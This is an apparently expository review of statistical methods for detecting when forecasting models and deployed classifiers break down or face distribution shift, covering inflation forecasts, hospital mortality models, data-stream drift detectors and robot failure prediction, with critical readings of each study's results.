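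For a linear model and squared errors, two real changes can also raise the average surprise loss. An increase in the noise variance raises it by the same amount. A change in the coefficients raises it by the average squared distance between the old forecast and the best new one. (The working paper halves this term, apparently by mistake.) The test can't distinguish these causes, which need different responses. If only the noise has grown, the best point forecast hasn't changed, so there may be no reason to change the model, but any interval around that forecast is now too narrow.

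The second step is a regression of the surprise losses on variables $z_t$ that the forecaster knows at time $t$:

$$SL_{t+\tau}=\delta_0+\delta_1^{\top}z_t+\text{error}.$$

Candidates for $z_t$ include earlier surprise losses, market volatility and leading indicators of the business cycle. The fitted equation is a simple loss predictor that uses today's values of these variables to give an expected surprise loss before the outcome arrives. A nonzero $\delta_1$ means that the variables help predict the loss beyond what the model's own average error predicts.

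### Forty years of the Phillips curve

Giacomini and Rossi applied both steps to the Phillips curve, a standard model that predicts changes in inflation from past unemployment and past changes in inflation. They used two versions of the US data. The real-time version contains the figures policymakers had at the time. It runs quarterly from 1978 to 2001, and the fitting window is 60 observations, so the forecasts begin in 1993. The revised version contains later corrections and runs monthly from 1948 to 2004, with a window of 241 months. The table gives p-values for the breakdown test for five choices of how many past values the model uses.

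| Forecast horizon | Real-time data | Revised data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | not available | 0.004 to 0.039 |
| 3 months | below 0.001 for one choice, 0.45 to 0.87 for the rest | 0.26 to 0.52 |
| 12 months | 0.002 or less | 0.11 to 0.95 |

The real-time data show a clear breakdown in the year-ahead forecasts, while the revised data show one only in the month-ahead forecasts. Both results come from the uncorrected test, and 60 observations is close to the window size that produced so many false alarms in the simulations. I expect this to inflate the real-time results somewhat, though p-values of 0.002 are hard to explain by overfitting alone.

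For the second step, they used the revised data and two kinds of explanatory variable. One was inflation volatility, measured as the variance of the change in inflation over the past 241 months. The others described how strongly the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) adjusted interest rates in response to inflation and to unemployment, and how gradually it did so. They re-estimated this policy rule over a moving window, so its coefficients changed as the Fed's behaviour did.

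Volatility predicted surprise losses a year ahead in all five versions of the model (p below 0.001), and so did the gradualness of the Fed's policy (p from 0.017 to 0.040). A month ahead, volatility and the Fed's response to unemployment were useful predictors. The response to inflation never predicted the losses on its own. Only three of the ten joint tests of the three policy coefficients at these two horizons gave p-values below 0.05, although the paper reports "strong evidence" that the coefficients matter jointly.

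The coefficient on volatility is negative, so the model did worse than expected after calm periods. This is partly because surprise loss subtracts the average in-sample loss, which is higher when the fitting window is volatile. The coefficient would therefore tend to be negative even if volatility didn't help predict the size of the next error. The finding is still useful to anyone who relies on the model's stated uncertainty, because it suggests that a model fitted in calm times understates its future errors. It doesn't show that those errors will be larger than the ones after volatile times.

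According to the fitted equation, the one-year-ahead forecasts broke down while Paul Volcker chaired the Fed (1979 to 1987), but not under his successor, Alan Greenspan. Yet the real-time test, which used only forecasts from 1993 or later, detected a breakdown at the same horizon. Giacomini and Rossi also fitted and tested the regression on the same surprise losses. The regression explains past breakdowns, but in this application they didn't check whether it would have predicted a new one.

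### Why parameter breaks are the wrong target

A more familiar way to check whether a model is failing is to test whether its coefficients have changed. In one set of simulations, Giacomini and Rossi kept the coefficients constant and used the actual history of US unemployment as the predictor. A standard test for parameter breaks reported a break every time, because it could not distinguish changes in the behaviour of unemployment from changes in the coefficients. With at least 100 observations in the fitting window, the breakdown test gave a false alarm in about 3% to 12% of simulations.

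Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, makes the general point that parameter breaks are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's forecasting ability to change. Her simplest example is a process

$$y_t=\beta_t x_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

and a forecaster who believes that $y$ is unpredictable and always forecasts zero. The expected squared error is the noise variance plus $\beta_t^2$ times the variance of $x$. The numbers below are illustrative.

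| Period | Coefficient | Variance of the predictor | Noise variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.6 | 1 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Third | 0.6 | 4 | 0.64 | 2.08 |

The coefficient changes between the first and second periods, but the forecasts are no worse. Between the second and third, the coefficient stays the same, but the expected loss doubles. A test for parameter breaks would flag the first change, which is harmless, and miss the doubling of the loss. Rossi therefore recommends evaluating the forecasts themselves, over short stretches of time instead of on average. Averages can hide serious failures because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Both the Fed and a survey of professional forecasters, for example, predicted too little inflation in the 1970s and too much for two decades after 1980.

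Many macroeconomic models assume constant volatility, which Rossi identifies as a source of breakdown whenever volatility changes. She points to models that let volatility vary, as financial models usually do, and argues for checking whether the whole forecast distribution stays accurate over time. The survey's probability bands for US output growth, for example, generally contained the outcome in normal times but were too optimistic in the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09, when users most needed them.

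Rossi also cites Ng and Wright, who found that the variables that would have helped to predict the 2007–09 recession differed from those that help in normal times. The regression of surprise losses has a similar problem, because its coefficients come from past breakdowns and the next one may have a different cause.

### Switching off part of a forecaster

An input test avoids the need for past breakdowns, because it asks only whether current conditions resemble the training data. Xue (2026), in *Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Forecasting*, uses one to control a neural forecaster with two parts. The first part follows a relation that ought to persist, such as electricity prices rising with net load (demand minus wind and solar output). The second is a residual component that adds whatever other patterns improved the fit in the past:

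$$\hat y=\text{structural forecast}+\gamma\times\text{residual correction}.$$

The weight $\gamma$ is close to 1 in familiar conditions. For electricity, the test computes a Mahalanobis distance from four quantities: demand, wind and solar output, net load, and the change in net load over 24 hours. If the distance exceeds a threshold taken from the 95th percentile of the training data, $\gamma$ shrinks towards zero and the forecast falls back on the structural part. The test requires no new prices, so it can lower $\gamma$ before the forecast fails.

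Xue tried this on a simulated series and on hourly German electricity prices from 2012 to 2017, when wind and solar output rose by nearly three standard deviations. Over that period, today's price became less useful for predicting tomorrow's, while the relation between changes in price and changes in net load stayed nearly the same. The table gives mean squared errors averaged over five training runs.

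| Data | Inputs rejected | Error without the test | Error with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, before the shift | 3.8% | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| Simulated, after the shift | 100% | 0.330 | 0.095 |
| German prices, before the shift | 0.5% | 0.142 | 0.141 |
| German prices, after the shift | 98.4% | 0.424 | 0.178 |

After the shift, the test cut the error by 71% on the simulated data and 58% on the German prices. Before the shift, it made forecasts slightly less accurate on the simulated data. Historical accuracy would not have given this warning. Across 96 conventional forecasters on the simulated data, the error before the shift had almost no rank correlation with the error after it (0.08).

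The experiment shows that the fallback was better than the full model after the shift. It is weaker evidence that the distance works as a graded warning, because a test that rejects nearly every input can't separate the bad forecasts from the good ones within the new regime. Xue also doesn't compare the distance with a measure of predictive uncertainty, so an ensemble's disagreement might have triggered the same switch. The choice of inputs helped too, because the test monitored wind and solar output, which is what changed. Like any input test, it would have missed a change in the relation between net load and price, which would also have made the structural forecast fail.

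### Forecasts with regimes built in

Other forecasting models account for regime changes in the forecast itself. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, trained on short sequences in which one linear relation replaces another. Their weights stayed fixed during testing, so they had to infer the change from the sequence. Their errors closely tracked those of a Bayesian method that weighs every possible time of change and minimizes expected squared error when its assumptions hold.

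Even so, the errors spiked at the change. Networks that weren't given its timing briefly had errors almost ten times those of a forecaster with no data, and they needed several more observations to recover. A network that was given the timing one step late recovered as soon as it had that information. A network given the date in advance avoided the worst of the spike, although it still had to learn the new relation from scratch.

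Knowing the date of a change also helped on real data. Dudley and colleagues gave a pretrained forecaster the distance in time to a known policy change in records of infectious disease in Thailand. This cut the error by about 25% for three-step forecasts that began shortly before the change and extended into the new regime. Adding the distance to the nearest scheduled Fed announcement also reduced errors for a US interest rate and the S&P 500 share index. These experiments scored point forecasts, so they don't show whether the networks' uncertainty rose at the right time.

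*DeRegiME* (Wood, Zohren and Roberts, 2026) builds regimes directly into its uncertainty estimates. The model makes one central forecast but assigns probabilities to as many as 16 noise regimes, each with its own spread and chance of extreme outcomes. These probabilities can differ by forecast horizon, so the model can predict turbulence tomorrow and calm next month. On data for the British pound, the regime probabilities shifted abruptly around the start of the eurozone debt crisis.

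Modelling regimes modestly improved the stated uncertainty in Wood and colleagues' comparison with a forecaster that adjusts a single heavy-tailed distribution to current conditions. Over ten datasets and three underlying networks, it reduced average outcome surprise by 20.3%. That percentage is hard to interpret, because the average surprise of a continuous forecast can be close to zero or negative. One dataset of transformer temperatures contributes half of the gain, and without it the average reduction falls to about 11%. For the main network, the improvement was roughly 0.06 nats per forecast, and the simpler forecaster did slightly better on three of the ten datasets.

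Whether a separate surprise signal still helps depends on what the regimes leave out. If a forecast distribution is correct given the whole history, no signal computed from that history can predict its excess surprise. The dates of policy changes helped in the disease and interest-rate forecasts because they added information that the series didn't contain.

Suppose a model has two regimes, calm, $N(0,1)$, and turbulent, $N(0,9)$, in which the current regime is likely to continue. As in the earlier changepoint example, a surprising outcome widens the model's next forecast, so a separate alarm for that outcome would add no information.

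If the outcomes now come from $N(5,1)$, a regime the model doesn't include, the model will assign nearly all its probability to the turbulent regime and forecast roughly $N(0,9)$, with the wrong centre and spread. Excess surprise will average 0.94 nats instead of zero, so a monitor such as the cumulative-sum test could still detect the problem. But a model with only the calm regime would average 12.5 nats. Including the turbulent regime removes most of the excess surprise, which makes the failure less severe but also slower to detect. None of the three papers on learned forecasters tests a separate surprise signal against uncertainty that already models regimes, so how often this happens in practice is unknown.

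## Data streams and hospital records: monitoring without labels

The inflation tests rely on learning the outcome of every forecast, usually within a year. People who run deployed models often can't count on that. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have defaulted. A hospital may need to pay a specialist to confirm each diagnosis, and privacy rules can stop it from keeping the training data for comparison. Many monitors therefore use only the model's inputs and outputs, without the outcomes, or labels.

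### Entropy in place of errors

Bifet and Gavaldà introduced ADWIN (short for adaptive windowing) in 2007 to detect changes in the average of a stream of numbers. Users normally feed it a model's errors, but Baier and colleagues fed it the model's uncertainties instead, which removes the need for labels.

ADWIN keeps a window of recent values. After each new value, it looks for a way to split the window into an older and a newer part whose averages differ by more than a threshold. If it finds one, it raises an alarm and discards the older part. Otherwise the window keeps growing. For values between 0 and 1, with $n_0$ in the older part and $n_1$ in the newer, the original threshold is

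$$\sqrt{\frac12\left(\frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4(n_0+n_1)}{\delta}}.$$

A smaller $\delta$ makes false alarms rarer but slows detection. Suppose a model's entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, averages 0.3 over 1,000 inputs and then rises to 0.5. With $\delta=0.002$, the alarm comes after about 225 more inputs. If the entropy rises only to 0.4, the alarm comes after about 4,200. Practical versions react faster when the values vary little.

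*An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (Winter, Jourdan and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on seven data streams. Three came from gas sensors, an electricity market and time-lapse images in changing weather, respectively. The other four were recordings of flying insects to which researchers had added artificial drift. Winter and colleagues trained each model on the first 5% of a stream and fed the entropy of its later forecasts to ADWIN. At each alarm, they retrained the model on the original 5% plus the most recent 1% of the stream.

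They compared five sources of entropy: a plain softmax, dropout sampling, an ensemble of three networks, SWAG, and ASH. SWAG fits a normal distribution to the weights a network passes through during training and averages predictions from sampled weights. ASH switches off the weaker activations in a late layer. The score was the Matthews correlation between predicted and true classes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

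With plain softmax entropy, the correlation on the gas stream rose from 0.273 without retraining to 0.455 with 36 retrainings. Averaged over all seven streams, the plain network scored 0.423 and the other methods between 0.417 and 0.426. SWAG was much better calibrated on nearly every stream, but this hardly helped. One likely reason is that ADWIN responds to changes in average entropy, and a network that always understates its entropy by the same amount still shows the same changes.

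Retraining on fresh data would probably help at any time, so these gains don't show that the alarms came at the right times. In an appendix, Winter and colleagues therefore retrained the SWAG model just as often but at even intervals.

| Stream | No retraining | Retraining at alarms | Evenly spaced retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas sensors | 0.299 | 0.460 | 0.387 |
| Electricity | 0.191 | 0.419 | 0.346 |
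| Time-lapse images | 0.520 | 0.540 | 0.555 |
| Insects, abrupt drift | 0.480 | 0.514 | 0.459 |
| Insects, gradual drift | 0.100 | 0.301 | 0.301 |
| Insects, gradual and abrupt drift | 0.299 | 0.445 | 0.483 |
| Insects, gradual and recurring drift | 0.160 | 0.302 | 0.344 |
| Average | 0.293 | 0.426 | 0.411 |

Retraining when an alarm fired worked clearly better than retraining at evenly spaced times on three streams and clearly worse on two. On average, evenly spaced retraining provided almost nine-tenths of the total gain. Some of that share may still be due to the alarms, since they determined how many retrainings the even schedule included.

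Two features of the experiment make the alarms look more practical than they are. Winter and colleagues set ADWIN's sensitivity separately for each stream, with $\delta$ ranging from 0.1 to $10^{-20}$, and someone monitoring a new stream wouldn't know which value to choose. Retraining also needs labels. The 52 retrainings on the gas stream could have used labels for up to half of it, and anyone with that many labels could measure the model's errors directly. The study doesn't compare entropy alarms with alarms based on errors, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a user loses by monitoring without labels.

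### Does uncertainty move before error?

A stronger argument for monitoring uncertainty would be that it gives earlier warning than errors do. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, argue that a classifier's probabilities change before its error rate does. Their signal, the PU-index, is the probability that the classifier gave to all the wrong classes together:

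$$u=1-p(y).$$

This index is outcome surprise on another scale, since $S=-\log(1-u)$. Computing it requires the true class $y$, so despite its name it isn't predictive uncertainty in the sense used here.

Lu and colleagues prove that the distribution of the index can change while the error rate stays the same, but that the error rate can't change without changing the distribution, because their histograms put all misclassified cases in one bin. A small example shows why this is useful. A two-class model makes 100 predictions with 90% confidence and 100 with 60%. At first it gets 10 of the confident predictions and 40 of the others wrong, as a calibrated model should. Then the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, and it gets 40 of the confident predictions and 10 of the others wrong, which is still 50 errors in total.

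| Average over 200 predictions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 25% | 25% |
| Entropy, in nats | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| PU-index | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Outcome surprise, in nats | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Only the index and the outcome surprise show that the model's confidence has become misleading, but neither theorem covers timing. The index can rise before the error rate does when inputs drift gradually towards the boundary between two classes. If the probability of the true class falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the index quadruples before the model makes a mistake. Entropy also rises in that case, from 0.33 to 0.67 nats, and it needs no labels. If the inputs stay the same and only the outcomes change, the changed outcomes are the first sign of trouble, so there is no general reason for the index to move first.

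The main experiments report how accurate a classifier was when it adapted after each alarm, so they don't measure timing either. Some version of the new detector ranked first in 17 of the 24 combinations of dataset and classifier with continual training. That count favours the new detector because it was tested with three threshold settings. The gains were also often small. With a neural network on the electricity data, for example, accuracy was 74.9% with the new detector and 72.3% with the best older one. These results suggest that outcome surprise is a good input for a drift detector that has labels, but they don't show that uncertainty gives earlier warning than errors.

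### Alarms from disagreement

Entropy can also rise while a model is still performing well, for example when a hospital starts admitting more of the patients the model is rightly unsure about. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M (disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring), a method meant to avoid such false alarms. Many models can fit the same training data equally well. If they also agree on new inputs, it matters little which one is used, but if they disagree, at least one must be wrong.

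D3M works in three steps.

1. Train a network whose last layer gives a probability distribution over the logits for each input, instead of a single set. The deployed model averages the resulting probabilities and predicts the most probable class.
2. Draw a batch of familiar inputs that the network hasn't trained on. For each input, sample logits, convert them to probabilities, and sample a class. Do this 5,000 times for the whole batch, and record the largest share of sampled classes that differ from the deployed model's predictions. Repeat with 1,000 batches to learn what is normal.
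3. Compute the same maximum for each batch of new inputs, and raise an alarm if it is among the highest 10% of the normal values.

The monitor no longer needs the training data after the second step, and it never needs to retrain the network.

The second step of D3M samples a class for each input separately. Unless the user flattens the probabilities first, the chance that a sampled class differs from the model's prediction is one minus the model's confidence. In a batch of 50 inputs with 90% confidence each, the largest number of disagreements in 5,000 draws is typically 14. If confidence falls to 80%, it is typically 21. In practice, D3M therefore monitors predictive uncertainty over a batch and adds no separate information about whether the inputs are unfamiliar, a consequence the paper doesn't discuss.

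The paper's guarantees apply to an idealised version that searches all models with low error on the training distribution for the one that disagrees most with the deployed model. They assume two classes and a shift in the inputs only. If no well-fitting model disagrees more on the new inputs than on the old ones, the false-alarm rate is at most

$$\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,O\!\left(e^{-n\epsilon_0^2+d}\right),$$

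where $\alpha$ is the chosen rate, $n$ the number of training examples, $\epsilon_0$ a safety margin on the training error, and $d$ a measure of how flexible the models are. For a large neural network, $d$ can easily exceed $n\epsilon_0^2$, and then the bound permits any false-alarm rate.

The number of new inputs needed for reliable detection grows with $1/(\xi-2\epsilon_f)^2$, where $\xi$ is the largest rise in disagreement for any well-fitting model and $\epsilon_f$ is the deployed model's original error. With an error of 5%, detecting a rise of 15 percentage points takes 16 times as many inputs as detecting a rise of 30. Detection can also fail no matter how many inputs arrive, because D3M compares the largest disagreement on new inputs with the largest on old ones, and these may come from different models. One model's disagreement can therefore rise sharply without exceeding another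 model's disagreement on the old inputs.

These results concern disagreement, and the step from disagreement to error is weak. The paper's lemma for that step assumes that the correct label for each input hasn't changed. It also requires disagreement to rise by at least $2(\kappa+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small error and $\kappa$ is an upper limit on how much the probability of any event differs between the old and new inputs. But disagreement is itself such an event, so its probability can't rise by more than $\kappa$, and the condition can hold only in the trivial case where $\kappa$ and $\epsilon$ are both zero. In Young's hidden-bit example, models that fit the data at $x=0$ can disagree about $x=1$, so the idealised alarm would go off even if the deployed model had guessed the bit correctly.

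### Benchmarks and internal-medicine records

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to harm the model: predicting heart disease at hospitals that had supplied no training data, classifying CIFAR-10.1 (new photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10), and detecting cancer in lymph-node slides from a new hospital. The table shows how often each monitor raised an alarm after 50 unlabelled inputs. Detectron, the closest competitor, trains new models to disagree on each batch, which requires the original training data.

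| Monitor | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Lymph-node slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 66% | 4% | 89% |
| Ensemble entropy | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The Mahalanobis distance, a measure of input surprise, raised an alarm only 4% of the time on the shift to CIFAR-10.1, below the 10% false-alarm rate the researchers were willing to accept. D3M beat ensemble entropy on all three benchmarks, but its results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points on heart disease. With 200 inputs, D3M detected at least 99% of cases on every benchmark.

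These figures probably overstate how well D3M would perform in practice. The researchers chose its settings partly for their high detection rates, which a hospital could do only if it already had data from the kind of harmful shift it wanted to detect. They also counted only runs whose false-alarm rate on familiar data was below 10%, a rule a hospital could apply before deployment.

The benchmarks contain no harmless shifts, so the researchers tested for false alarms on hospital records. The data covered more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, and the model predicted death within 14 days from about 900 features, such as laboratory results and diagnoses. The researchers trained and validated the model on records from before 2018, then applied it to each half-year through 2021. Its performance barely fell, although the period included the pandemic. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%,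 D3M raised few alarms, and fewer than the other monitors.

In a second test, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually added patients over 85. Mortality was 0.8% in the younger group and 7.8% in the older one, and the model's performance fell clearly as the share of older patients grew. All the monitors detected this, including those that respond to any change in the inputs, so the test is weak evidence that D3M can distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. The stable years are better evidence, but they provide only one example of a harmless shift.

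### Tests that use labels as they arrive

Once outcomes arrive, even late, a monitor can test whether the model's loss has actually risen. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, raise an alarm when

$$\hat L_t>\hat U+\epsilon_{\text{tol}}.$$

Here $\hat U$ is an upper confidence limit on the model's normal average loss, $\hat L_t$ is a lower confidence limit on its average loss since deployment, and $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the increase the user will tolerate.

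An ordinary confidence limit would raise too many false alarms. If a limit has a 10% chance of being wrong when calculated once, the chance that it is wrong at least once grows as it is recalculated. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a confidence sequence, a series of limits wide enough that all of them hold together with the stated probability. If the average loss never exceeds the tolerated level, the chance of ever raising an alarm stays below a figure chosen in advance, however often the user checks. This holds for any kind of drift, as long as the cases are independent and the loss has a known maximum. Raw outcome surprise has no maximum, so users must cap it or monitor something else, such as errors or the Brier score.

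They tested the method on handwritten digits with several kinds of distortion. Only shifting the digits sideways, which looks harmless to people, consistently raised the network's error rate by more than the tolerated ten percentage points. In most runs, the test raised no alarm for blurred digits or digits with a zigzag drawn across them. A monitor of input surprise might well have ranked these distortions differently.

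The test can be slow because its average includes every case since deployment. Suppose a model makes 10% errors on its first 1,000 cases and 30% afterwards, and the alarm level is 17.5%. Even with no statistical margin, the average takes 600 more cases to reach that level. If the error rate rose after 10,000 cases instead, it would take 6,000 more. Starting a new test at every step solves this, but it limits how often false alarms occur instead of preventing them altogether. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences (2023)* uses a related approach, whose expected delay is shorter when the loss rises more.

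Regime-switching models can also detect a change in the errors. In *Autoregressive Based Drift Detection Method*, Zoubeirou A Mayaki and Riveill (2022) fit such a model to the series of errors, then blend the old predictive model with a newly trained one. The new model's weight depends on the upper quartile of the errors in each regime. If that quartile rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the new model gets a weight of 0.75.

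*WATCH* tests for a change by placing bets. It gives each new case a score, such as the size of the model's error, and calculates a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of earlier scores at least as high. If nothing has changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the p-values will be low. One fair bet multiplies the money by $2(1-p)$, which averages 1 when the p-values are evenly spread. If nothing has changed, the chance of ever reaching 100 units is therefore at most 1%, but eight p-values of 0.05 in a row would be enough.

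Podkopaev and Ramdas object that standard versions of this method react to any change, even a harmless one. WATCH partly answers this objection by weighting the earlier scores to allow for an expected shift in the inputs. Suppose 20% of past patients were elderly and had the highest errors, and the elderly share then rises to 50%. Without weights, a typical elderly patient would have a p-value of about 0.10. Counting each past elderly patient 2.5 times and each younger one 0.625 times raises it to 0.25, the correct value now that elderly patients make up half of the total. The test then raises no alarm over the expected change in patients but can still detect a change in their outcomes. Unlike the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas, it doesn't measure whether that change raises the average loss above a tolerated level.

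### Replacing outcomes with predicted errors

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapt the test to cases where no labels arrive by replacing the true errors with a loss predictor's estimates. These estimates are usually too inaccurate to use directly in the test, so the researchers use them only to flag cases likely to have a high error. They set the flagging threshold on labelled data to catch as many high-error cases as possible while keeping mistaken flags below 20% of all flags.

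Suppose the monitor flags 10% of the original cases, and 2% of all cases are mistaken flags. If it later flags 20%, and mistaken flags still make up at most 2% of all cases, then at least 18% of cases must have high errors. That is well above the 8% it correctly flagged before, so the monitor raises an alarm. The real test also allows for sampling error. The guarantee against false alarms depends on the assumption that mistaken flags don't become more common. If the newly flagged cases are ones the model handles well, the alarm is false.

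The researchers created more than 7,000 shifts across four tabular datasets. The flagging method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. A method that used the predicted errors directly detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. A shift counted as harmful for a method if the same test would have raised an alarm with the true errors, so the two sets of harmful shifts differ.

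In a harder test, the researchers trained income classifiers in each US state on 2014 census data and applied them to other states and years. The flagging method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. A method that used the predicted errors directly detected only 1% of the harmful shifts. The test counted any increase in error as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been too small to matter.

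Amoukou and colleagues note that a calibrated classifier's own probabilities could replace the learned loss predictor, with forecasts near 50% serving as flags. Their main experiments don't include that baseline, so we can't tell from them whether the loss predictor adds anything to the classifier's uncertainty.

### What a label-free monitor cannot see

Suppose a new drug-resistant infection doubles the death rate among some of a hospital's patients, but the records of incoming patients look the same as before. The model therefore keeps making the same forecasts, which are now wrong for those patients.

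If the relationship between inputs and labels changes but the distribution of inputs stays the same, no monitor that uses only the inputs and a fixed model can detect the failure. This applies to disagreement, loss predictors, entropy and input surprise, however much unlabelled data they receive. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise an alarm 5% of the time whether or not this failure has occurred.

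A monitor without labels may still detect drift that also changes the inputs. For example, a new infection might raise patients' temperatures, and the monitor could then detect that something had changed. Inferring harm from this still requires an assumption that connects inputs to outcomes. D3M's theory assumes that the correct label for each input is unchanged, which rules out concept drift.

Label shift is a more useful assumption when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. The relation between symptoms and disease then changes, because the same symptoms now indicate a higher risk, but unlabelled data can reveal the change. Suppose a test is positive for 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. If the share of positive tests is $s$, the share of patients with the disease is

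$$\pi=\frac{s-0.1}{0.7}.$$

A rise in positive tests from 17% to 31% implies that prevalence has risen from 10% to 30%. If the disease has begun to cause different symptoms, the calculation will be wrong, and the error may not be visible in unlabelled data.

A small number of labels can replace these assumptions. Prediction-powered methods average the predicted losses over all cases, then correct that average with the gap between actual and predicted loss in a labelled sample. Suppose a monitor predicts a 10% error rate both for 10,000 patients and for a random sample of 200 of them. If checking the sample reveals a 20% error rate, the corrected estimate for all the patients is 20%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* applies the idea to the running average loss and limits the probability of a false alarm. The checked cases must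 be representative, because an audit of only the patients the monitor flagged could miss a failure among the others.

For many models, labels do arrive, but late. The hospital model's forecasts of 14-day mortality can be checked after two weeks, so a label-free alarm gains at most those two weeks plus the time a label-based test needs to collect enough deaths. With mortality around 4%, collecting enough deaths may take longer than two weeks.

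## Robot manipulation: novelty and action uncertainty combined

A robot's attempt at a task usually succeeds or fails within minutes, but by then the robot may already have broken something, so a useful alarm has to go off during the attempt. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, an alarm that combines one measure of input surprise with one of predictive uncertainty. The paper reports how well each measure works alone and how well they work together, so it tests almost directly whether surprise adds anything to uncertainty.

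The robots learned by imitation. People demonstrated a task, and a neural network called a policy learned to produce similar movements from camera images and the robot's position. Each policy is generative, meaning it samples a plan from a probability distribution instead of computing a single best movement. A plan covers the next 8 or 16 steps, and the robot carries out the first 4 or 8 before planning again.

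### Two signals

FIPER measures novelty by random network distillation. One network, $g$, has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation into a list of numbers. The numbers mean nothing in themselves. Another network, $f$, learns to reproduce them, using only observations from successful runs. The novelty score of an observation $o$ is the copying error:

$$s(o)=\lVert f(o)-g(o)\rVert.$$

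$f$ copies $g$ well on familiar observations but usually not on unfamiliar ones, because it wasn't trained to match $g$ there. Both networks receive the policy's internal features instead of the raw image, so visual details that the policy ignores have little effect on the score. The drawback is that the novelty score can't distinguish a new object from a familiar one if the policy's features don't. Li and colleagues found the same problem in image classifiers.

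The uncertainty measure is action-chunk entropy. Each time the robot plans, the policy samples a batch of 30 to 256 plans. For every future step $i$, the method divides the space around the robot's hand into cells and finds the share $p_{i,c}$ of plans that put the hand in cell $c$. It then adds up the entropies, in bits:

$$A=-\sum_i\sum_c p_{i,c}\log_2 p_{i,c}.$$

Entropy suits this purpose better than variance because a task often has several good solutions. Suppose half the plans pass 10 cm to the left of an obstacle and half pass 10 cm to the right. The variance is 100 cm², and the entropy is 1 bit. If the policy has no clear plan and its samples are spread evenly over those 20 cm, the variance falls to 33 cm², but the entropy, computed over cells 2.5 cm wide, rises to 3 bits. Entropy still measures only uncertainty about what to do, not whether it will work, so a policy that always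 samples the same wrong movement has an entropy of zero.

Imitation policies often recover from a brief disturbance. FIPER therefore adds up each score over a sliding window of recent planning steps and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds.

### What the thresholds guarantee

Collecting failures can damage a robot, so Römer and colleagues set the thresholds on successful runs alone, using conformal prediction. The simplest version records the highest score in each of $M$ successful runs and ranks these maxima from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm rate of $\delta$, the threshold is the maximum with rank

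$$\lceil (M+1)(1-\delta)\rceil.$$

With 50 successful runs and $\delta=0.1$, the threshold for a signal is the 46th smallest of the runs' maximum values. If a new successful run comes from the same distribution, its maximum is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 51, so it exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most 10%. With only ten runs, the lowest false-alarm rate this method can guarantee is one in 11, because a new run has that chance of having the highest maximum. Requiring both signals to exceed their thresholds keeps the guarantee, since the combined alarm can't go off more often than either signal would alone.

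The guarantee covers successful runs in conditions like those of the calibration runs. It puts no limit on missed failures, or on false alarms when the robot copes well with something new. It also doesn't cover the paper's main results, because they use a more sensitive threshold that treats each time step separately. If each of 20 steps had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of successful runs would trigger at least one. Römer and colleagues also trained the novelty network on the same runs that they used for calibration, so the copying errors on those runs are probably too small, which makes the threshold too low.

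FIPER raised a false alarm in 35% of successful runs in the tests, most of which took place under altered conditions. The two threshold types that do have the guarantee gave false alarm rates of 13% and 16%, above the intended range of 1% to 10%.

### Five tasks

Three of the tasks were simulations that required the policy to push blocks into boxes of matching colour, place a block on a target area, or push a T-shaped object into position. Each had 50 successful runs for training and calibration and between 300 and 800 test runs. The other two tasks used real robots, one to fold a rope into a pretzel and one to push a chair under a table. Each had 10 calibration runs and 20 test runs. To provoke failures, the tests included blocks of different sizes, ropes in new starting positions and chairs at new angles. A run failed if the robot did not complete the task within a time limit.

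Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged. An alarm that always or never goes off scores 0.5. Timestep-wise accuracy also gives more credit for earlier detection, so a failure detected 30% of the way to the time limit counts as 0.7 instead of 1. Flagging every run at the first step still scores only 0.5 on this measure. The table gives balanced accuracy, with timestep-wise accuracy in brackets.

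| Task | Novelty alone | Action entropy alone | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.59 (0.52) | 0.65 (0.54) | 0.66 (0.54) |
| Stacking blocks | 0.70 (0.62) | 0.73 (0.62) | 0.73 (0.62) |
| Pushing a T-shape | 0.55 (0.54) | 0.71 (0.56) | 0.71 (0.55) |
| Folding a rope | 0.72 (0.55) | 0.82 (0.75) | 0.85 (0.68) |
| Pushing a chair | 0.80 (0.74) | 0.80 (0.69) | 0.96 (0.83) |
| Average | 0.67 (0.59) | 0.74 (0.63) | 0.78 (0.65) |

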